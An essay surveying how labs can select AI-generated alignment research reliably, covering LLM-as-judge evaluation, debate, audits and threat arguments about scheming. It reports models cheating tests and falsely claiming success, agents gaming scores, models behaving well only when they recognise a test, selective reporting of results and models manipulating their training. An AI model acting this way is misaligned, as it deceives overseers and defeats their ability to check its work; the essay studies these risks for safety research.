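### Using one model as another's answer key

Expert time is expensive, so researchers often treat a strong model's verdicts as correct and test other models against them. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) used GPT-4o's verdicts to rank 15 models in two ways. One ranking was based on how well GPT-4o rated the models' answers to users' requests, and the other on how often the models agreed with GPT-4o when they acted as judges. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

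Building a usable answer key required discarding every comparison in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. This removed 50.7% of the comparisons on Arena-Hard and 58.3% on AlpacaEval, whose requests are more open-ended. The correlation was much lower without this step. The test therefore covers only the comparisons on which GPT-4o was consistent, and its verdicts on those could still be wrong.

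A model's errors can distort such a test. Suppose the model that supplies the answer key chooses the better of two papers 80% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with it on 80% of pairs. A judge that had learned to share most of the model's mistakes might agree on 90%, and the test would rank that judge above the perfect one. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if the answer key was right in every disagreement, to 90%, if the key was wrong in every one.

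Liu, Liu and Cohan also compared their method with votes on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. Combined with a set of automatically checkable instructions, the method produced a ranking of 23 models that had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's. This is good evidence that the method can rank models. Choosing a single research result is harder, because a ranking of models averages over hundreds of requests, which removes much of the random error.

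### What selection procedures can do

All these tests miss some errors, so a lab also needs to limit the damage from those errors. It can give its auditors logs and code, and it can choose judges that make different mistakes. The procedures in the following table can be added to either measure.

| Procedure | Effect on random error | Effect on systematic error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second evaluator kept out of the search | Gives a fresh estimate without the winner's luck | Reduces errors that the second evaluator does not share | Another evaluation of each finalist |
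| Shrinking scores toward the average | Corrects overestimates and gives noisy scores less weight | None | A sample of repeated scores |
| Random audits | Measures how often it leads to wrong choices | Measures it too, if the audit can see the flaw | Careful checks of work that is often bad |
| Partial lottery | Does not reduce it, and adds chance to the choice | Reduces the reward for inflated scores | Passing over some of the best work |
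| Critique or debate | Little direct effect | Reduces errors that the critic sees and the judge checks | One or more extra model calls per candidate |

### A second evaluator kept out of the search

In the earlier example of a hundred methods, a second evaluator with independent errors would give the winner an average score of 1.77, its true quality, instead of 3.55. One more evaluation therefore gives the lab a realistic estimate. The lab can also rescore the ten highest-scoring methods and choose by the average of both scores, which improves its chance of finding the best one.

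This reduces a systematic error only if the second evaluator can detect it. In the earlier example, 56 of the 100 selected candidates had a flaw that raised their scores. Suppose the second evaluator rejects 70% of flawed candidates and 10% of sound ones. About 17 flawed candidates and 40 sound ones remain, so the flawed share falls to 30%. If the second evaluator can't detect the flaw either, the share stays at 56%.

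The lab must also avoid making the second evaluator part of the search, which can happen even if the agents never see its scores. For example, if the lab runs 20 equally good searches and keeps the result with the highest second score, that score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. To get an unbiased estimate, the lab then has to measure the result a third time. A long project that follows this procedure needs a steady supply of new tests.

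### Shrinking scores toward the average

A lab can correct for noise without new evaluators by moving each score toward the average:

adjusted score = average + *r* × (score − average).

Here *r* is the score's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between candidates. The lab can estimate *r* by running some of its methods twice and correlating the first scores with the second.

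Suppose the hundred methods have an average score of 6.0 out of 10, and single runs have a reliability of 0.4. Method A scored 9.0 in one run, and method B averaged 8.0 over five runs. Averaging five runs cuts the variance of the random error to a fifth, so the reliability of B's average is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6/5), or 0.77.

| Method | Runs | Raw score | Reliability | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
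| A | 1 | 9.0 | 0.40 | 6.0 + 0.40 × 3.0 = 7.2 |
| B | 5 | 8.0 | 0.77 | 6.0 + 0.77 × 2.0 = 7.5 |

B is now ahead, although A had the higher raw score. The lab does not have to drop A, because A's true quality is still very uncertain. Four more runs of A would make the two methods equally well tested, and A might turn out to be better.

Shrinkage cannot correct a systematic error, because the error recurs when the lab repeats the runs, so the lab cannot distinguish it from quality using the repeated scores. If half of the lasting variation came from a judge's preference for confident write-ups, the correct adjusted scores would be about 6.6 for A and 6.8 for B.

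The choice of average also matters. If A belongs to a family of methods that usually works well, the average of all hundred is too low a starting point for it. For a completely new kind of method, the lab has no relevant average, and pulling its score toward the average for ordinary methods could penalise it for being unusual.

### Random audits of selected and rejected work

Labs usually recheck the results they keep. If 5% of those results have a particular flaw, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of 59. Auditing only the selected results, however, cannot reveal good work that the lab rejected.

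Suppose an evaluator keeps 100 of 1,000 results. The lab picks 30 of the 900 rejected results at random and has an independent team rebuild each one. The team finds that three were good. The best estimate is that 10% of the rejected results, or 90, were good, but with such a small sample the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 240. Even if the team had found none, there could plausibly be more than 80 good results among those rejected. Audits of this size can show that an evaluator is rejecting much good work, but they cannot measure a small loss.

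The sample of rejected candidates has to be random so that reviewers can estimate how many good candidates the evaluator placed near the bottom. An evaluator that fails to recognize good research of an unusual kind would place it there. Reviewers often prefer to reconsider candidates that came close to the threshold, and they will find more good ones among them, but that sample leaves out the candidates near the bottom.

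An audit reduces an evaluator's errors only if someone acts on the findings, for example by changing the evaluator's instructions. The audit also needs a more reliable method than the evaluator it checks. Sending rejected results back to the same evaluator would mainly reveal random error. Independent replication can also reveal systematic errors, but most of the money will go to replicating results that were rightly rejected. In research on whether an advanced model hides its goals, even a careful replication measures only a proxy for whether it does.

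### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, the evaluator removes the weakest candidates and selects at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013. Reviewers then do not have to make fine distinctions that their scores cannot support.

In the earlier calculations, drawing at random from a wider pool of top-scoring candidates helps slightly if serious flaws raise the score, but lowers quality if they don't affect it. Suppose a tenth of the candidates have such a flaw, and one lab draws from its top 10% while another draws from its top 1%. If the flaw doesn't affect the score, the first lab's choice has an average true quality of 0.94 and the second lab's 1.58, so the wider draw is 0.64 standard deviations lower. If the flaw raises the score, the averages are 0.17 for the first lab and 0.01 for the second.

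A lottery also gives agents less reason to raise a method's score past the threshold, because a higher score does not improve its chances of selection. Agents still have a reason to exploit the evaluator to reach the threshold, and a good candidate that the evaluator ranks at the bottom still has no chance. The lab could give every candidate a small probability of selection, but it would then spend some of its budget on low-scoring work, most of which is bad.

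Because the draw picks winners at random from the candidates above the threshold, the lab can follow up the winners and check whether those with higher scores turned out better. If they did not, the lab has learned, without running a separate experiment, that its evaluator cannot rank candidates within that group.

### Debate and assisted critique

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that help people judge work they could not judge reliably on their own. Two strong models argue before a weaker judge, which may be a person or another model. The idea is that a model looking for faults can point out an error the judge would have missed. In simple critique, only one model comments on the work before the judge decides.

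*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. In debate, one model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its answer, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

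The results are in macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The middle columns show how many problems each model solved alone.

| Task | Debating model, problems solved | Judge, problems solved | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
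| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points. The gains in the second and third rows could be due to chance.

A large gap in problem-solving ability was neither necessary nor sufficient for debate to help. In the first two rows, the debating model led the judge by almost the same margin, but only the first judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked the answer much less often and tended to summarise the critic's opinion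 instead. This explanation is plausible but needs further testing, because it rests on only five pairs of models.

Where debate worked, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most when agents produce a lot of bad work. If 10 of 100 results are sound, and a judge accepts eight of them along with 30% of the 90 unsound ones, 23% of the accepted results are sound. If a critic reduces the share of unsound results accepted to 20%, that figure rises to 31%.

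Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. A lab could therefore get nearly the same improvement from a single critique, which takes less compute than a full debate. Before relying on a single critique, the lab would have to check whether its critic is better than its judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend this check, but it requires problems with known answers. Judgements about the importance of a result have no known answers, so there the lab would face the experimenter's regress again.

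Other experiments confirm that the effect of debate depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. The two models were about equally accurate before the debate, so initial accuracy did not predict whether debate would help. The paper also stresses the need to record what judges believe before a debate, because researchers may otherwise credit the debate for answers the judges already knew.

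Weak judges may do better if the models cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge then checks the result. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation can also hide a mistake that both models make, because they have no disagreement to resolve and the judge sees only their consensus.

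The evidence for debate is strongest when the critic knows something the judge does not. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier experiments found clear gains when only the debaters could read the source text, and smaller gains or none when the judge could read it too. A critic with access to an agent's logs might therefore help a judge that has time to read only the paper, but nobody has shown that this works for research whose quality experts dispute.

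Debate is also harder to apply when a judge must decide how strongly many results together support a conclusion. A critic can point out an error in one experiment, but someone judging a model's safety must also estimate how far dozens of experiments share the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate may fail here because they lack a good way to combine evidence with correlated errors.

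## Can AI-produced alignment research be selected safely?

Labs can't safely test whether an advanced model would do serious harm if given the chance, so they have to rely on alignment research that uses proxies. If that research is wrong, the first clear sign may come after a lab has deployed a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this endangers a leading plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. Under the plan, developers first build agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that they aren't scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals). These agents help to show that the next, more capable generation isn't scheming either, and that generation does the same for its successor. People hand over more of the research each time. Bowkis and colleagues ask what could go wrong even if no agent tries to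 sabotage the research.

Small risks add up along such a chain. If each of ten generations independently has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 60%.

### How an error could go unnoticed

The program's main product is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. The lab needs this estimate to be low and calibrated, meaning that if the lab gave a hundred models a 1% chance of scheming, about one would be scheming. No lab will run that test, so someone has to judge from the research whether to trust the estimate.

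That judgement involves fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise and on which people make systematic errors. Someone must decide what a model's behaviour in an honesty test implies about its behaviour in use, how strong the combined evidence from several related results is, and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. If people misjudge these things, agents that learn from their feedback will make the same mistakes, and human reviewers will tend to miss them.

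Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations from spring 2026 as evidence that models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures don't measure the error rate in ordinary research, because the tasks left no honest way to succeed. The testers also caught the behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

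Other sciences have progressed despite many bad judgements because later work corrected them. This has gone well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Alignment researchers can also learn from mistakes on models too weak to do lasting harm. But for stronger models, the safety assessment decides whether the lab uses the model, and an overly optimistic assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that agents must make these judgements reliably the first time.

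### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

Human alignment researchers also make systematic errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI agents' errors may be harder to find. The first is optimization, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Selection alone can have a similar effect. In the earlier calculation, a hidden flaw that raised the score was present in 10% of all candidates and 56% of the top 1%.

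Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent that writes a test for scheming might save it as "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could read the name and behave well. A reviewer who knows to look for this can fix it in seconds. But models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might recognise a test from signs that a human reviewer would never think to check.

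The other three reasons are that agents share weights and training data, which makes their errors more alike; that they produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry; and that a solution for superintelligence might rest on concepts people cannot understand.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Experiments have repeatedly measured errors that models share, as with the panel of nine judges that was worth about two independent votes. But the claims about unfamiliar mistakes and incomprehensible arguments rest on examples and conjecture, and mistakes that look strange to people might be obvious to an AI reviewer. The argument also lacks a direct comparison of how many errors survive review in alignment papers written by people and in those written by agents.

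Selection is riskier when agents choose the measures as well as the methods. In Anthropic's April 2026 weak-to-strong study, people defined the score that the agents tried to raise. If an agent had proposed a flawed score, the flaw could have affected every method tuned to it.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose a lab thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe model passes every study, and an unsafe model passes each one half the time, so each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe. After ten passes the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the lab is 99.9% confident that the model is safe.

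This calculation treats the studies as independent. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all assume the same theory of model behaviour, the persona selection model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an assumption is false, and that the results don't make it any more or less likely. If it is false, the studies say nothing about safety, and the chance that the model is safe stays at 50%. After *n* passes, the lab's confidence should be

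0.9 × 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1) + 0.1 × 0.5.

| Studies passed | Confidence if independent | Confidence with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 95.0% |

After ten studies, the risk that the model is unsafe is about 5%, roughly fifty times what the lab would calculate if it ignored the assumption. More studies of the same kind can't raise the lab's confidence that the model is safe above 95%. An eleventh would add about 0.04 percentage points. An equally informative study that didn't need the assumption would raise confidence to 97.4%. A lab choosing its next study should therefore care more about what the study assumes than about how convincing it looks on its own.

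Good results can also be evidence that the assumption is false. Suppose every model, safe or not, would pass every study if the assumption were false, whereas ten passes would happen only about half the time if it were true. After ten passes, the lab should raise its estimate that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%, and its confidence that the model is safe falls to 91%.

Selective reporting would be even worse. In this example a safe model never fails, so an agent that ran twenty studies and reported only the ten passes would leave out ten failures that show the model is unsafe, assuming the theory is right.

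One reader of the paper replied on the forum LessWrong that people know AI-written research is unreliable and will give it less weight, so millions of papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones would. On this view, the main problem is lost productivity, not overconfidence. But the discount keeps the lab below 95% confidence only if it applies to the assumption the studies share. If the lab just counts each study for half as much, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.41 instead of 2, and ten passes still give 97% confidence, while twenty give 99.9%.

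The lab can apply that discount only if it knows about the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering. These diagrams record which conclusions depend on which others, so that a shared assumption is counted once. They work only for the dependencies that someone has noticed. Others may involve a whole group of papers without showing up between any two of them, or may appear suddenly. For example, if the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so fails at the same time.

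Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to contain what the agent learned from it. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would be the score. People could check a handful of studies far more carefully than thousands. But the score measures agreement with the original conclusions, so a false assumption behind all of them could carry over into the new studies.

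### How much of it is ordinary science?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work partly inspired the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, is more hopeful. In 2025 he argued that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, though he also thinks failure is plausible. His first goal is AI that does this research as well as the best human experts. People would then have to evaluate expert-level work, which is easier than evaluating a superintelligence's work.

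Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. For some research, they can see whether an agreed metric improves. In ordinary science, they need to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments. For what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. He counts much of alignment research as ordinary science, including experiments on how models behave and what happens inside them. Since scientists have a good record of evaluating work in physics and biology, he expects them to be able to evaluate this kind of alignment research too.

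A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work more than this suggests. The commenter had found two very different figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. The commenter's explanation was that one experiment hadn't measured reabsorption at all. Carlsmith answered that scientists can probably test this explanation once someone suggests it. That is fair, but it doesn't help scientists notice when an explanation is missing. Similarly, a researcher can usually check a gap that an agent points out in a paper, but it is much harder to check an agent's report that nothing is missing.

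Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that automate biology or software will need reliable evaluation too. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that a company can get by without judging work in advance because it eventually sees the results. If it hires a bad head of marketing, for example, it will notice that it has no new customers. Alignment researchers may not be able to wait for the consequences of bad work to appear.

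Carlsmith wants to use empirical alignment research as a stepping stone to conceptual alignment research. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, the inner workings of models, and how training carries over to new tasks. For instance, if people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an agent at level 1 and test it at level 2 to get some indication of how it would do at level 3.

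However, an agent could pass at level 2 because it has learned to be right or because it has learned to convince the graders, and its results at that level may not show which. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about training agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that they will learn to design good ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agents may learn the wrong thing, and people who can't judge the new tests won't know. Scalable oversight could make judging easier by splitting a question into parts, but experts would still disagree about some of them, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the real one. The debate experiments in the previous section mostly used problems with known answers, so they don't show how well debate would work on such questions.

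Carlsmith's view is closer to that of Bowkis and colleagues than it first appears. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that, for a system at the level of human experts, this won't require major theoretical advances that experiments cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues think that combining the evidence could produce a disastrous mistake even when the experiments are sound.

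### Letting benchmarks choose the method

Some alignment problems may not need a human to judge each result. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment at Anthropic on ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They cite the warning by Bowkis and colleagues but argue that their task is comparatively safe to automate, because an objective benchmark determines whether a fix works.

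For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters), and each attempt got about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could not train the model on a stronger model's answers. They saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement carried over.

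| Failure | Share of the gap closed | How the unseen benchmark differed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 67% | An unseen family of disguises |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
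| Privacy violation | 57% | Another part of one of the same benchmarks |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from one of the same benchmarks |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Conversations in which the user keeps pushing back |

Chen and colleagues measured the percentages on the benchmarks that the agents optimized. On the unseen benchmark, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In audits, where another AI model invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better for almost every failure and length of conversation. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which suggests that using several measures helped.

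Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on three of them no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep revising theirs. The agents' score is also the highest of roughly 150 scored methods, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. If all 150 were equally good, the best would score about 2.6 standard errors too high by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore read the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

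### What the checks have in common

The unseen benchmarks, the audits and the tests on larger models make it unlikely that the agents only learned the quirks of one test. They protect less against an error in the definition of the problem, because they all use the same definition. Chen and colleagues define deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. The audit instructions call for new situations that provoke the behaviour the benchmarks measure. A model that misled people with carefully chosen true statements might do well on all of these checks.

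Some checks overlap in other ways. For privacy and power seeking, the unseen test was a different part of a benchmark the agents had optimized against. Chen and colleagues also used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading methods to try on larger models, then measured those models on the same benchmark. The audits are the cleaner test because nobody used them to choose the method in the main experiment, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the audit situations and judged the behaviour.

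The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also checked them for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often when an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported was among these 39 attempts. The count would omit any cheating that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise.

The check on general abilities was also loose. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With 200 test prompts, a method would fail the check only if its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't certify that they are unchanged. A lab that selected methods this way could sacrifice usefulness without the score showing it.

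The attempts were much alike. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some answers to others. The agents shared a survey of earlier research and could read each other's results, so it is unsurprising that they converged. But 150 similar attempts are weaker evidence than 150 independent ones would be that no better approach exists.

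In a smaller experiment closer to the plan Bowkis and colleagues worry about, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the audit score itself, so its result is not an independent check, unlike the audits in the main experiment.

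The study gives good evidence that agents can reduce a failure once people have defined it and built several ways to measure it. This is useful for problems like the lab's, where a model doesn't admit uncertainty. But a safety assessment must also estimate the risk from failures that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research, and list unknown failures, which have no benchmark to optimize, as a problem for future work.

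### Plausible research that solves nothing

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the greatest danger is work that looks good at first glance but is worthless, which he calls slop. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) describes a lab that asks an early, roughly human-level AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence and gets slop. The lab can't safely test the solution on a superintelligence, so it believes the problem is solved and goes ahead. This can happen even if the AI isn't scheming.

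Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help. Wentworth expects a search for arguments to find ones that sound good to the lab's own researchers long before it finds a real solution. This is again the problem of selecting on a judge's approval. He calls this the median way things go wrong, which is his judgement rather than a measured probability.

In an earlier essay, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth compared the lab to a client who hires an expert in a field the client doesn't understand. The client asks for the wrong thing, can't tell a good expert from a confident but incompetent one, and doesn't notice when the work has failed. Being able to try again doesn't help, because the client believes the first attempt worked. Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn as much about alignment as they can, since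 even partial understanding helps.

A reply below that essay points out that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it. If it weren't, someone who did solve alignment could never convince anyone else. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from delegation, if people proceed slowly and examine each proposal. How much easier checking is depends on the work. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but checking that a list of dangers is complete may be nearly as hard as writing the list.

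People can also select the best answer to the wrong question. A LessWrong commenter complained that Bowkis and colleagues' paper barely covers how researchers formulate problems, and gave two examples from outside AI. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages using models based on a period when house prices had only risen. The mathematics was sound, but the models failed together when prices fell. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Researchers outside the engineering teams had to point out that pilots could be confused about what the autopilot was doing.

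The objection is partly fair, because Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the hard-to-supervise tasks only in a footnote. Another commenter, who tests physical AI systems, thought existing engineering methods could help, because testers can measure which situations they have covered and search systematically for kinds they have overlooked. The commenter didn't expect these methods to prove that a list was complete or to show whether a test was relevant to alignment.

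### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Carlsmith expects people to evaluate experimental alignment research about as well as they evaluate other sciences, whereas Wentworth expects them to accept a lot of slop. Researchers could test this with a method suggested by Bowkis and colleagues, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with the help of agents. The share of errors the second team missed would be direct evidence of how well the review works, although planted errors may differ from natural ones.

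Another factual question is whether skill on tasks people can grade carries over to tasks they can't. Sandwiching and tests on recent research can help answer it, but both work only where people already know the answer. Whether a serious failure would come with enough warning is harder to test in advance, and much of Bowkis and colleagues' case depends on it. If dangerous models first misbehave in small ways, a lab can learn from its mistakes, as scientists in other fields do.

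People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about whether to use a model. Suppose using a safe model brings a benefit of 1, using an unsafe one does harm *H*, and not using it brings neither benefit nor harm. A lab with confidence *p* that the model is safe should then use it only if *H* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*). That limit is about 1,000 times the benefit at the 99.9% confidence from ten independent studies, but only about 19 times at the 95% that allows for a shared assumption. If the harm is the permanent loss of human control, many people would consider it far greater than either limit.

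But waiting may also be risky. Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research largely because he fears AI will speed up work on capabilities while human alignment researchers fall behind. He also wants developers to slow down, but he worries they won't for long. Someone who expects a rival to release a model with a 20% chance of being unsafe may accept a 5% risk that they would refuse if everyone could wait.
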